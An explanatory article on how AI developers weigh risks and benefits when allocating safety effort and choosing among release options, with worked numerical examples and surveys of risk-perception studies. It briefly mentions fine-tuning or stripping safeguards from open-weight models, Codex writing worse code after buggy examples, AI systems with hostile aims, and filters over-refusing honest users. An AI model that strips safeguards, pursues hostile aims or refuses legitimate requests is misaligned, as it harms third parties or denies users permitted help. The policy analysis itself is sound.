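# Weighing risks and benefits in AI safety work and release decisions

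## The decisions and the terms of the comparison

Weighing risks and benefits in AI safety concerns two decisions that every developer of large AI models must make. The first is which dangers to study and which protections to build with limited researchers, computing power and time before launch. The options include testing whether a model helps people make weapons, defending the model against theft, and monitoring for fraud. The second is whether to release the finished model to people outside the company, restrict it to some of them, delay its release, or withhold it altogether. People who disagree about these choices are often comparing different things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced much of the dispute over freely downloadable models to studies that had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

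The two decisions also depend on each other. Safety work produces safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. Which safeguards work depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Monitoring users helps only while they have to access the model through the developer. A company that plans to publish its model for download has to do its safety work earlier, for instance by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot reactivate an ability the model never acquired.

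### The release options

Any release centres on the model's weights, a file of numbers set by training that determines what the model produces in response to a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, used systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 to arrange the ways of sharing a system along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (through a programming interface, or API), downloadable, and fully open, where training data and code are released with the weights. Towards the open end, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over its risks. Four positions on this gradient matter most for release decisions.

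The most closed option is for the developer to keep the model for internal use. Only the developer's own staff and systems can then run the model, and the developer can in principle log everything they do. It can also switch the model off. The online post *Staged release* counts use inside the laboratory as "deployment" but reserves "release" for making the model available to users outside it. Keeping a model in-house still carries some risk, because thieves may take the weights and strip out the safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

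A developer can instead give access to selected partners, such as auditors, security firms or a few customers. If the partners use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can record their requests and revoke their access. This control is limited, because partners can share screens or passwords, and a partner that has received the weights can pass them on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI offered it through hosted access in 2022, before the planned release of its weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

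With hosted public access, anyone who signs up can use the model through a chat application or an API, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can watch for abuse, limit how many requests a user sends, block accounts and withdraw the model. These controls don't prevent all misuse. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own data, which can override its safeguards. Withdrawing the model stops future use, but users keep any text or code they have already obtained.

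Anyone can download, run and change a model with open weights. By default, the developer cannot see how it is used afterwards, although companies that run open models for customers know which models they host and could help with monitoring. Websites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody else saved. Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited. Open weights also have benefits that hosted access cannot fully match. Researchers can inspect the model's internals, hospitals or banks can run it without sending data to anyone, and speakers of languages that the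 large companies neglect can adapt it.

Staged release moves a model through these positions over time. The term described OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2 in progressively larger versions. For hosted models, it now means, more loosely, starting with few users or features and adding more later. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last, after safety evaluations were complete. This is the company's own account, from the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

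How many people use a model depends on more than the channel through which it is released. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people have the hardware, the skill and a version of the model that suits their needs. They give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to run locally. At about $25,000 per chip, that came to some $200,000 before the price of servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. A free chat window may therefore reach more people, including malicious ones, than weights that only a well-funded laboratory can run. But expense is a weaker barrier than it seems, because a skilled team can remove the safeguards from an open model once and republish the result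 for everyone else.

### Expected net benefit and the kinds of risk

The expected net benefit of an action is the sum of its benefits, each multiplied by its probability, minus the sum of its harms, each multiplied by its probability. Every term is a difference from some alternative. For an action *a* and a stated alternative *b*:

ENB(a, b) = Σᵢ [pᵢ(a) − pᵢ(b)] × Bᵢ − Σⱼ [qⱼ(a) − qⱼ(b)] × Hⱼ

Bᵢ is the size of benefit *i*, and pᵢ(a) and pᵢ(b) are the chances that it comes about under the action and under the alternative. Hⱼ, qⱼ(a) and qⱼ(b) are the same quantities for harm *j*. Because the formula subtracts the chances under the alternative, benefits and harms that would have happened anyway add nothing to the total. A bracket on the harm side is negative when the action makes the harm less likely, and this counts as a gain. For example, a release might lower the chance of a break-in by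 helping software companies repair flaws before criminals find them.

The alternative has to be explicit because the answer depends on it. A release may look better than never releasing but worse than waiting three months for better safeguards. For a decision about safety effort, the alternative is whatever the same people would otherwise have worked on.

Evidence can help estimate the probabilities of benefits and harms. It helps less with their sizes, because adding them up requires a common unit for lives, money and scientific progress, and no measurement provides one. The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so a release that enriches one group at another's expense can score the same as one that spreads its gains widely.

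Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. Definitions differ somewhat. Kapoor and colleagues count intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search allow. The report on open model weights by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, compares open models with other existing technologies, including closed models, and also considers risks other than misuse. Estimates of marginal risk depend a good deal on the baseline. Open weights add whatever misuse the hosted safeguards were stopping if the baseline is a hosted version of the same model, but they may add very little if it is a rival's equally capable open model. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small marginal risks can add up to a large total.

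Residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, can differ sharply from marginal risk. A model that readily explains how to write malicious code has a high residual risk, but its marginal risk is low if a free model of equal skill already does the same. For open weights, residual risk depends on how well the safeguards withstand tampering, and so far most withstand it poorly. Tse and colleagues report that researchers needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to break leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They conclude that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it, regardless of how it behaves at release.

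An action is irreversible to the extent that the developer cannot later restore the earlier situation. A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Keeping control of the weights therefore has what economists call option value, even before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous, because the developer can still act on what it learns.

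### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and compares releasing it through hosted access, releasing it with open weights, and withholding it, which scores zero. The model would bring 10 units of benefit a month for 20 months. There is a 10 percent chance that it would also give criminals serious help, causing 250 units of harm a month. Nobody can tell beforehand whether it would, but this becomes clear after one month of use. Monthly benefits and harms are the same under both kinds of release, so that the comparison isolates the effect of withdrawal. Under hosted access the developer withdraws a dangerous model after the first month, but it cannot do so with open weights.

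| | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model proves harmless (90%) | 200 | 200 |
| Model proves dangerous (10%) | 10 − 250 = −240 | 200 − 5,000 = −4,800 |
| Expected net benefit | 180 − 24 = **+156** | 180 − 480 = **−300** |

The developer should host this model rather than publish its weights, even though the model and the odds are the same in both columns. This result holds over a wide range of odds. With these monthly figures, publishing the weights is worse than withholding the model once the chance of danger passes 4 percent, but hosting remains better than withholding until the chance reaches about 45 percent.

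Withdrawal has this value only if the developer notices the misuse. Each month of delay in the dangerous case lowers the expected value of hosted access by another 24 units, so a developer that needed more than seven and a half months to detect the misuse would do better to withhold. If all the harm occurred on the first day, the ability to withdraw would be worth almost nothing. The assumption of equal benefits also favours hosting, since open weights may well be more useful. Open weights would have to bring 25 units a month to match withholding and about 33 to match hosted access.

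The baseline can change the answer too. Suppose a comparable open model is already available, so that 70 percent of the criminal harm would happen anyway. The expected harm of publishing the weights falls from 500 units to 150, and the release now passes because its benefit of 200 exceeds the harm by 50. But the benefit has to be discounted too, because the other model also gives honest users much of what they want. If it already supplies 70 percent of the benefit, only 60 units remain to set against the 150 units of harm, and the release fails again.

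People who accept all these definitions still disagree about when to release. Some would release whenever expected benefits exceed expected harms. Others would hold a developer responsible only for the risk that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Another proposal is to give selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, access first so that they can fix what attackers would exploit. A final view is that some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. Instead, a developer sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability above which it will not release a model without a safety case, however large the benefits. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its setting.

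## Why attention to a system's risks does not show that it does net harm

Each of these views depends on an estimate of harm, and much of the evidence comes from developers' own studies of what could go wrong with their models. Such a study does not by itself show that a model is likely to do more harm than good, though readers can easily take it as an admission that it is. Under some conditions, however, safety work is real evidence of danger.

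### The Codex and GPT-3 statements

In 2021 OpenAI published a paper introducing Codex, a language model that writes computer code. In a section on the model's hazards, the researchers wrote that their focus on risks did not mean they expected the technology to have a net-negative impact. They said risks deserved particular attention because risks "may be subtle or require deliberate effort to address", while they expected the benefits to be more obvious and "automatic" for most users and others affected.

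*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, made a similar but weaker statement a year earlier. The researchers focused on harms "not because we believe the harms are necessarily greater", but to encourage efforts to study and reduce them. They thought the model could advance both beneficial and harmful applications, and they did not suggest that the benefits would arrive by themselves. Neither paper claimed to have shown that benefits exceed harms.

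The Codex analysis covered over-reliance, misalignment (roughly, the model failing to do what the user wants when it is able to), bias, jobs, security, energy use and law. To study misalignment, the researchers showed Codex three solved programming problems before each new one, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers also asked it for code that creates encryption keys, and it frequently chose clearly insecure settings.

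Other findings were reassuring. The researchers found no case in which Codex detected software flaws better or more efficiently than existing scanning tools. They judged that it did not make malware materially easier to write, which amounts to a low marginal risk. A reader who took the presence of a security section as a sign of danger would have misread these findings.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in general form. A team first tests what the model can do, because nobody yet understands well how such models fail. The team then looks for hazards from several kinds of source, including the model's applications, design and legal setting. It gives each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination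 determines whether managers must stop operations, may choose to accept the risk, or can let it pass.

One sample hazard in the framework is that Codex continues a programmer's buggy code with further bugs. This was rated 2B, which the framework classes as unacceptable. Safeguards such as code-checking tools and clearer documentation lowered the rating to 2C, which means senior management decides whether to accept the risk. Misuse of Codex to build weapons systems was more severe, but it was rated 1E, or acceptable with management review, because the model could not yet do anything so complex.

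The procedure has no step for estimating benefits. Khlaaf and colleagues credit Codex with "a plethora of benefits" but do not measure them, and their table has no column for what users gain. They do weigh the burden of safeguards, since they recommend reducing residual risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This design is sensible for finding and controlling hazards, but a manager who has to accept or reject a 2C risk needs information about benefits from another source.

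### One side of a sum

A risk report helps estimate only the harm part of a system's expected net benefit. Even if the report reliably estimates 30 units of harm, the system could do net harm or net good, because its benefits might be 10 units or 300. Many reports only list possible harms, without estimates of how often they would happen, so a list may be long more because the team was thorough than because the model is dangerous.

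Makers of beneficial products also study their dangers. Drug companies, for example, record the side effects of medicines that save lives. Hazard analysis came to AI from safety-critical engineering, and Khlaaf and colleagues took their probability scale from a US military standard. Some discussion of harm is routine in AI research. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), which tests language models on reasoning problems, reproduces a checklist with a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts, and the answer given is yes. When every author faces the same question, we can infer very little about a system from its author's discussion of harm.

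### How much a published analysis should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI systems do net harm, and that developers publish hazard analyses for 90 percent of the harmful systems and 80 percent of the others. These numbers are invented. There are then 9 analyses of harmful systems and 72 of the rest. Someone who knows only that a system has a published analysis should put the chance that it does net harm at 9 in 81:

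P(harmful | analysis) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%

The analysis raises the probability of net harm only from 10 percent to about 11, because developers publish such analyses at nearly the same rate whether or not their systems do net harm. The starting estimate matters far more. Someone who already thought that 60 percent of AI systems do net harm would end at about 63 percent, so this argument gives a committed sceptic no reason to become optimistic.

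Other publication rates give different answers, with the starting probability still at 10 percent:

| Harmful systems with an analysis | Other systems with an analysis | Chance of net harm if there is an analysis | Chance of net harm if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 90% | 7% | 31% |

Safety work becomes strong evidence of danger when developers do it mainly in response to warning signs. If a company runs a quick test for weapons knowledge on every model but a six-month study only after a worrying result, news of the study reveals that the quick test went badly. Costly precautions can be informative for the same reason. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) describes Anthropic unveiling a model so powerful that it gave access only to a few selected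 partners. Turning away customers costs money, so a company has less reason to do it for a model it considers harmless, though it might have other motives, such as publicity or a shortage of computing power. Even a model with dangerous abilities may not do net harm, because the same abilities often make it useful.

The last row describes a world in which careful developers both build safer systems and publish more about them. In that world, a published analysis is a mildly good sign and the absence of one is a bad sign. Nobody can look up which row is closest to reality, because that would require a list of the systems that turned out to do net harm. A reader can usually learn more by reading the analysis than by guessing at publication rates. For Codex, the finding about insecure encryption keys should raise the reader's estimate of harm, and the malware finding should lower it.

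### What the disclaimer leaves unproved

OpenAI's researchers were right that studying a system's risks does not imply that it does net harm, but they had not tested their expectation that Codex's benefits would be automatic. They wrote that Codex could help programmers navigate unfamiliar code, let non-programmers draft software, and aid education. Their experiments measured how often its programs worked, not whether people got more useful work done, which researchers have since tried to measure.

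The paper itself gives reasons to doubt that everyone affected would benefit automatically. According to its economic appendix, engineers spend much of their time on tasks other than writing code, and someone has to phrase requests precisely and review the results. A team that used Codex to produce more but sloppier code might look efficient while shifting the work to reviewers and testers. Khlaaf and colleagues add that people without hardware, an internet connection or technical skills would miss the direct economic benefits.

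A more defensible reading of "automatic" is that benefits get noticed without special effort. Users notice when a tool saves them time, and the company selling it has every reason to help them do so. An insecure key may go unnoticed for years, and its victims may never have used the tool. This difference is a reason to look harder for risks and bears on how developers should rank their safety work, but it doesn't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

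Safety work does not show that a system is net beneficial either. In the example with rates of 90 and 80 percent, a published analysis lowers the chance that a system is *not* net harmful from 90 percent to 89. A company that points to its hazard analysis as proof that its product is good for the world makes the same mistake as the critic. Safety work can make a product better by producing safeguards that prevent harm, but Khlaaf and colleagues said it was still an open question how much the Codex safeguards would reduce each risk.

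### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics instead think companies warn of danger because it makes their products sound powerful, and perhaps because it persuades governments that only these companies can be trusted with the technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the obvious response to a developer who says future AI could be vastly more powerful: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Critics see hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about warnings of a jobs crisis from his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei.

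Axios replies that large developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders can't yet observe. Some people have also warned of danger after leaving the companies that would profit if such warnings were marketing. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

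These departures are good evidence that some of the concern is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and the companies' own statements may still have commercial motives. It is also unclear how much warnings about AI help a company commercially. Axios cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the use of AI, though a company might be trying to impress investors or governments instead of consumers.

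If the charge that warnings are marketing is correct, developers issue them whether or not their systems are dangerous. A warning is then equally likely in either case, so it should not change our estimate of harm. The charge is therefore a reason to disregard warnings, but it does not support the claim that the systems are safe. It also means that the same warnings cannot be cited as proof of harm. Independent tests of the models would be more useful than guesses about developers' motives.

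### How people read precautions and disclosures

Much of the evidence on whether people treat precautions as signs of danger concerns electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. Scientists have not established any health risk from these fields. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave 246 people, mostly students and employees at the University of Innsbruck, one of eight short texts. Every text mentioned the debate about the fields and stated that current exposure limits protect the public. Some added a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or Switzerland's decision to tighten its limits tenfold. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened on a seven-point scale (p = 0.009), though the effect was small. Adding a sentence about scientific uncertainty made no significant difference.

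In their second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. It did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust in public health protection (p = 0.021). In a study of 639 people from two Swiss universities, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006, *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*) again found that precautions could raise concern and did not increase trust. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013, *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*) also reported unintended effects on perceived risk in an experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries.

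Later work suggests the pattern is less general. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* summarises a 2020 systematic review of such studies. Precautionary advice had no significant effect on the perceived risk of electromagnetic fields in general, but it slightly increased the perceived risk of phones and masts. Its effects on trust were inconsistent. The cause is also in some doubt. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions a study in which participants tended to see more risk after reading any brochure on the subject, even a purely technical one.

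*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Researchers randomly assigned 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece to read basic information, the same text with tips for reducing exposure, or the text and tips with an explanation of what "precaution" means. The tips did not significantly raise worry (3.31 with the basic text and 3.44 with the tips, on a seven-point scale) or lower trust (4.44 and 4.42), but they increased how dangerous people thought phones were for someone who took no precautions, from 3.90 to 4.26. People who also read the explanation, which was meant to reassure them, worried more (3.61) than those who read only the basic text. All these differences are much smaller than the gap in worry between the Greek participants (4.30) and the German ones (2.55).

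These tips covered things people could do themselves, such as using a headset. The 2005 texts mostly described measures taken by authorities, which are closer to a developer restricting its own model. The older results may therefore be the better guide to how people read a developer's precautions, although they come largely from university students.

Two experiments from 2026 tested disclosures about AI directly. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, studied 500 US adults' views of chatbots as a source of health information. A control group saw only the usual short disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among the card readers, a moderate difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Confidence in deciding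 when to use a chatbot did not improve. Unlike the control group, the card readers also rated each risk's importance and wrote a reflection, so some of the effect may come from the extra time they spent thinking about risks.

At least some of the fall in trust was not due to misunderstanding. Without the cards, people who understood language models less trusted them more, and the cards reduced this gap. Participants became less inclined to choose chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but they still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

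In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to take the user's side and had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with it. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. People also underreacted to banners that correctly warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These banners lowered trust slightly (d between −0.11 and −0.18), but did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

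All these studies measured worry, trust or willingness to act. None of their reported measures covers whether people think phones or chatbots do more harm than good, so the studies test the faulty inference only indirectly. They suggest that disclosures can make people somewhat warier of a technology. The reverse error is also possible. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, cites evidence that trust labels can make users trust AI systems more, though not always.

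### What a penalty on candour would do

Suppose two companies sell equally risky models. One searches for hazards and publishes what it finds, while the other never looks. If customers treat the published report as proof of harm, they will move to the second company, whose model has flaws nobody has tried to fix. The first company will learn to publish less, and may also investigate less, because a company that hasn't looked can truthfully say it knows of no problems.

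In the numerical example, suppose this pressure halves publication in both groups, to 45 and 40 percent. A system with a published analysis still has an 11 percent chance of doing net harm, because the ratio between the two rates has not changed, though the public now has analyses of about 40 systems instead of 81. Programmers who know that Codex tends to choose insecure keys can check for them, but they can't do the same for a flaw that a developer kept quiet or never discovered. If companies withheld only their worst findings, the published analyses would also make AI look safer than it is.

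Warning people about risks may lose a developer some users. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who saw the explicit warnings said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again (d = −0.15 and −0.11). In studies with 181 AI developers, designers and media professionals, *RiskRAG* (2025) found that fuller risk reports encouraged a more cautious choice of models. A good report should do that, but if only one of two similar models has such a report, people may avoid that model even when the other is riskier. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4 percent of model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. That figure doesn't show whether developers left the rest blank because they feared losing users or because they lacked time or interest.

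Requiring an analysis from every developer would remove most of the penalty, since publishing one would no longer set a company apart. The research checklist works this way, though it may produce formulaic answers. Customers can have a similar effect by asking a company that hasn't published an analysis for one before they choose its product over a competitor's. Another approach is to present risks and benefits together. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a short summary of both for an AI system, and reports that it helped experts as well as laypeople in a test with 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public. For such a card to inform a release decision, the evidence for the benefits would need to be as good as the evidence for the risks, or the benefits section would be little more than advertising.

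## How to divide effort among safety problems

A hazard analysis usually lists more dangers than a developer has the staff to work on. Developers can choose better among them by estimating how much difference the next researcher, or the next batch of chips, would make to each one. Ranking the dangers by size can send effort to a problem that nobody can do much about, or to one that other people are already solving.

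### The marginal rule

Under the marginal rule, each additional unit of effort goes where it removes the most expected harm, or adds the most expected benefit, that nobody would otherwise have dealt with. For a harm, the value of the next unit is

V = q × H × r × u

Here q is the probability of the harm, H is its severity, r is the share of the risk that this unit of work removes, and u is the chance that nobody else would do the work. For a benefit of size B, the value is Δp × B × u, where Δp is how much the work raises the chance of the benefit. Both formulas give the expected net benefit of doing the work compared with leaving it to others.

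The share r is for the next unit of work, so it usually shrinks as a team grows. The first people on a problem fix what is easy, and later ones get less done. A developer that follows the rule keeps moving people from problems where V is low to problems where V is high, until V is about equal across the problems it works on. Some problems get nobody, because even the first unit of work would do more good elsewhere.

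People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, often make the same comparison with three other terms. Importance is the expected harm at stake, q × H. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that goes away when total effort on it rises by one percent. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. Suppose tractability is 0.2. If 100 people work on the problem, one more person raises the effort by 1 percent and removes 0.2 percent of the risk. If 10 people work on it, one more raises the effort by 10 percent and removes about 2 percent. The share r therefore combines tractability with neglectedness.

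The chance u is a separate matter because it depends on what other people will do later. A problem that few people study today may attract hundreds of researchers after the first public accident, in which case work done now would only have made the solution arrive sooner. An evaluator can easily count the same researchers twice, once for having done the easy work and again for being likely to do the rest.

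### An example with three projects

In this invented example, a developer has one team to assign for a year. The team could build monitoring against fraud (a likely but moderate harm), work on preventing an unlikely catastrophe, or build a tutoring product that competitors would very probably build anyway.

| Project | At stake | What the team achieves | Chance nobody else would do it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
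| Fraud monitoring | 80% chance of 100 units of harm = 80 | removes 10% = 8 | 50% | **4** |
| Catastrophe prevention | 1% chance of 50,000 units of harm = 500 | removes 2% = 10 | 80% | **8** |
| Tutoring product | 300 units of benefit | 50% chance of success = 150 | 2% | **3** |

The tutoring product looks fifteen times as valuable as the work on the catastrophe before we adjust for what others would do, but it ranks last after the adjustment. It would rank first again if the chance of competitors building it fell from 98 percent to below about 95 percent.

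Timing can also justify working on the product. Suppose competitors are certain to build it, but six months later than the team would, and its 300 units of benefit are spread evenly over ten years. Six months of benefit are worth 15 units, so with a 50 percent chance of success the team's work is worth 7.5, almost as much as the work on the catastrophe. The argument that the market will supply the product is therefore incomplete without an estimate of when.

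The ranking of the two safety projects is no more certain. Fraud monitoring ranks higher if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, or if the team would remove less than 1 percent of the risk rather than 2 percent. Nobody can measure either number that precisely. The two projects would also rank equally if no bank or other company would do the fraud monitoring in the developer's place.

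With more teams, the developer would probably split them between the two problems. If a second team on the catastrophe achieved half as much as the first, it would add 4 units, the same as the first team on fraud. A developer with three teams would then put two on the catastrophe and one on fraud, even though it considers the catastrophe more valuable to work on.

### Risks first, or the benefits that markets neglect

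Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known case for working on risks before benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that market forces will bring about AI and many of its benefits anyway, whereas the risks are not predetermined and deliberate action can greatly change them. In terms of the formula, u is small for most benefits and large for most risks. OpenAI's researchers reasoned similarly when they expected Codex's benefits to come automatically. Amodei also worried that AI companies that talk at length about benefits would sound like propagandists, which is a reason to talk about risks but not to work on them.

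The economic reasoning behind the argument is sound but limited. Companies earn money from the benefits they sell, but when a tool helps someone attack a third party, the victim usually bears the harm, so the company has too little reason to prevent the attack. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that AI laboratories' actions have huge effects of this kind on others, which the laboratories are unlikely to take into account.

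But markets also supply some safety. Fortune (2026) points out that many of Anthropic's steps against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want. A product team would do some of that work anyway. Safety researchers who want to make a difference should therefore look for protections that customers won't pay for, such as those that mainly benefit people who never use the model.

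Amodei's later choice of subjects also depended on what others were neglecting. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that his 2024 essay described the benefits of AI partly because neither enthusiasts nor safety advocates were giving people something inspiring to fight for. By 2026, he thought that enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions while real danger had come closer, so he turned to five groups of risks: AI systems with hostile aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of very rapid change. He stresses that some or all of them might never materialise.

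The same reasoning can favour work on benefits. Poor patients and speakers of small languages can't pay much, so companies may never build what would help them most. If the tutoring product in the example served a language that no competitor planned to support, u might be 50 percent instead of 2, and the project would be worth 75 units if the benefit stayed the same size. Even with a much smaller benefit, it could be worth more than either safety project. Some neglected benefits would also protect people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions that safe and powerful AI could automate measures for preventing other catastrophes.

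IFP, a US think tank, proposes that if automated AI research passed a threshold of serious risk, governments should encourage companies to shift computing power and talent away from the risky research. Companies could use these resources to spread existing AI to more users and develop new applications, or to make further automation safer and society more resilient. Someone can accept this proposal without deciding whether benefits or safety should come first, as long as they think either is a better use of additional computing power than making the most dangerous systems more capable.

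### Catastrophes first, or the harms people already suffer

The case for putting catastrophes first rests partly on their size and partly on their neglect. *ARCHES* gives several reasons not to expect that people will avoid extinction by default. People are bad at estimating the chances of rare or unprecedented events, politicians may not plan beyond their own time in office, and official risk assessments rarely count future generations. Everyday harms are less neglected because their victims complain, sue and vote. Anthropic made a related argument in an early statement of its views on safety, saying that its picture of rapid, disruptive progress might be completely wrong but was plausible enough to justify serious research and planning.

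In its 2025 framework for frontier models, Meta (2025) used the need to prioritise to justify a narrow scope. The framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, because Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across many theoretical risks. An outcome must meet four criteria to be included:

- Meta can describe a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
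- The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Nobody can currently bring it about at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using existing tools.
- The harm would be immediate, or else inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three of these criteria track parts of the marginal rule fairly well. Devastating harms have a high H, harms that existing tools can't cause are ones the model would add, and harms without a remedy are ones that later work can't repair. But the requirement that Meta be able to simulate the path favours dangers that a company knows how to test, and a danger may be hard to simulate because nobody understands it well. A slow harm that people could still reverse fails the last criterion even if it is very large. Meta says that the framework does not reflect everything it assesses, so these exclusions are less serious than they would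 be in a complete safety plan.

People who would prioritize present harms can point out that the evidence for those harms is much better. A team working on fraud can count cases before and after a change and drop what failed. A team that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.98 percent will never see the difference, and it may work for years on something useless. Feedback makes work more effective and so raises r, although certainty alone does not make a harm more important in expected terms.

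*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a more ambitious argument. Its premise is that AI can threaten human existence only through human frailty, roughly the failings of the people who build and use it. If so, reducing those failings would reduce the existential risk, and society has good reason to reduce them anyway because they cause harm now. The conclusion is that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

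The argument's last step is weak because better habits among developers and users, even if they lowered the chance of catastrophe, might lower it by much less than dedicated work would. Still, a ranking should include such indirect reductions. If fraud monitoring in the example also removed 0.5 percent of the catastrophic risk, and there was an 80 percent chance that nobody else would achieve this, its value would rise by 2 units to 6. If it removed 1 percent, its value would be 8, equal to that of the dedicated project.

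In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) asks critics of long-term concerns why we should not care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. He recommends addressing them together to avoid inefficient specialisation. This is good advice for finding work that helps with both kinds of risk, but a laboratory with one free team still has to choose which problem to assign it.

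### What safeguards make possible and what they cost

Safety work can also bring a release forward. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a statement by Anthropic that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep pace with what the models can do. Suppose a delayed model would bring 10 units of benefit a month, and a larger safety team would finish its safeguards two months sooner. The extra staff would then add 20 units of benefit, on top of any harm they prevent. If the developer would have released the model on the same day anyway, the only gain is the reduction in harm.

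Safeguards can also destroy benefits, most obviously when a model refuses legitimate requests, so the value of a safeguard should include the harm to the people it obstructs. If a million people ask about computer security and 100 of them are criminals, a moderate filter might stop 90 of the criminals and refuse 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. A stricter filter might stop 95 of the criminals but refuse 5 percent of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. The stricter filter would then refuse 8,000 more honest users for each additional criminal it stops. That may be worthwhile if the criminals want to shut down hospitals, but hardly if they want help with a crude phishing email that they could write themselves.

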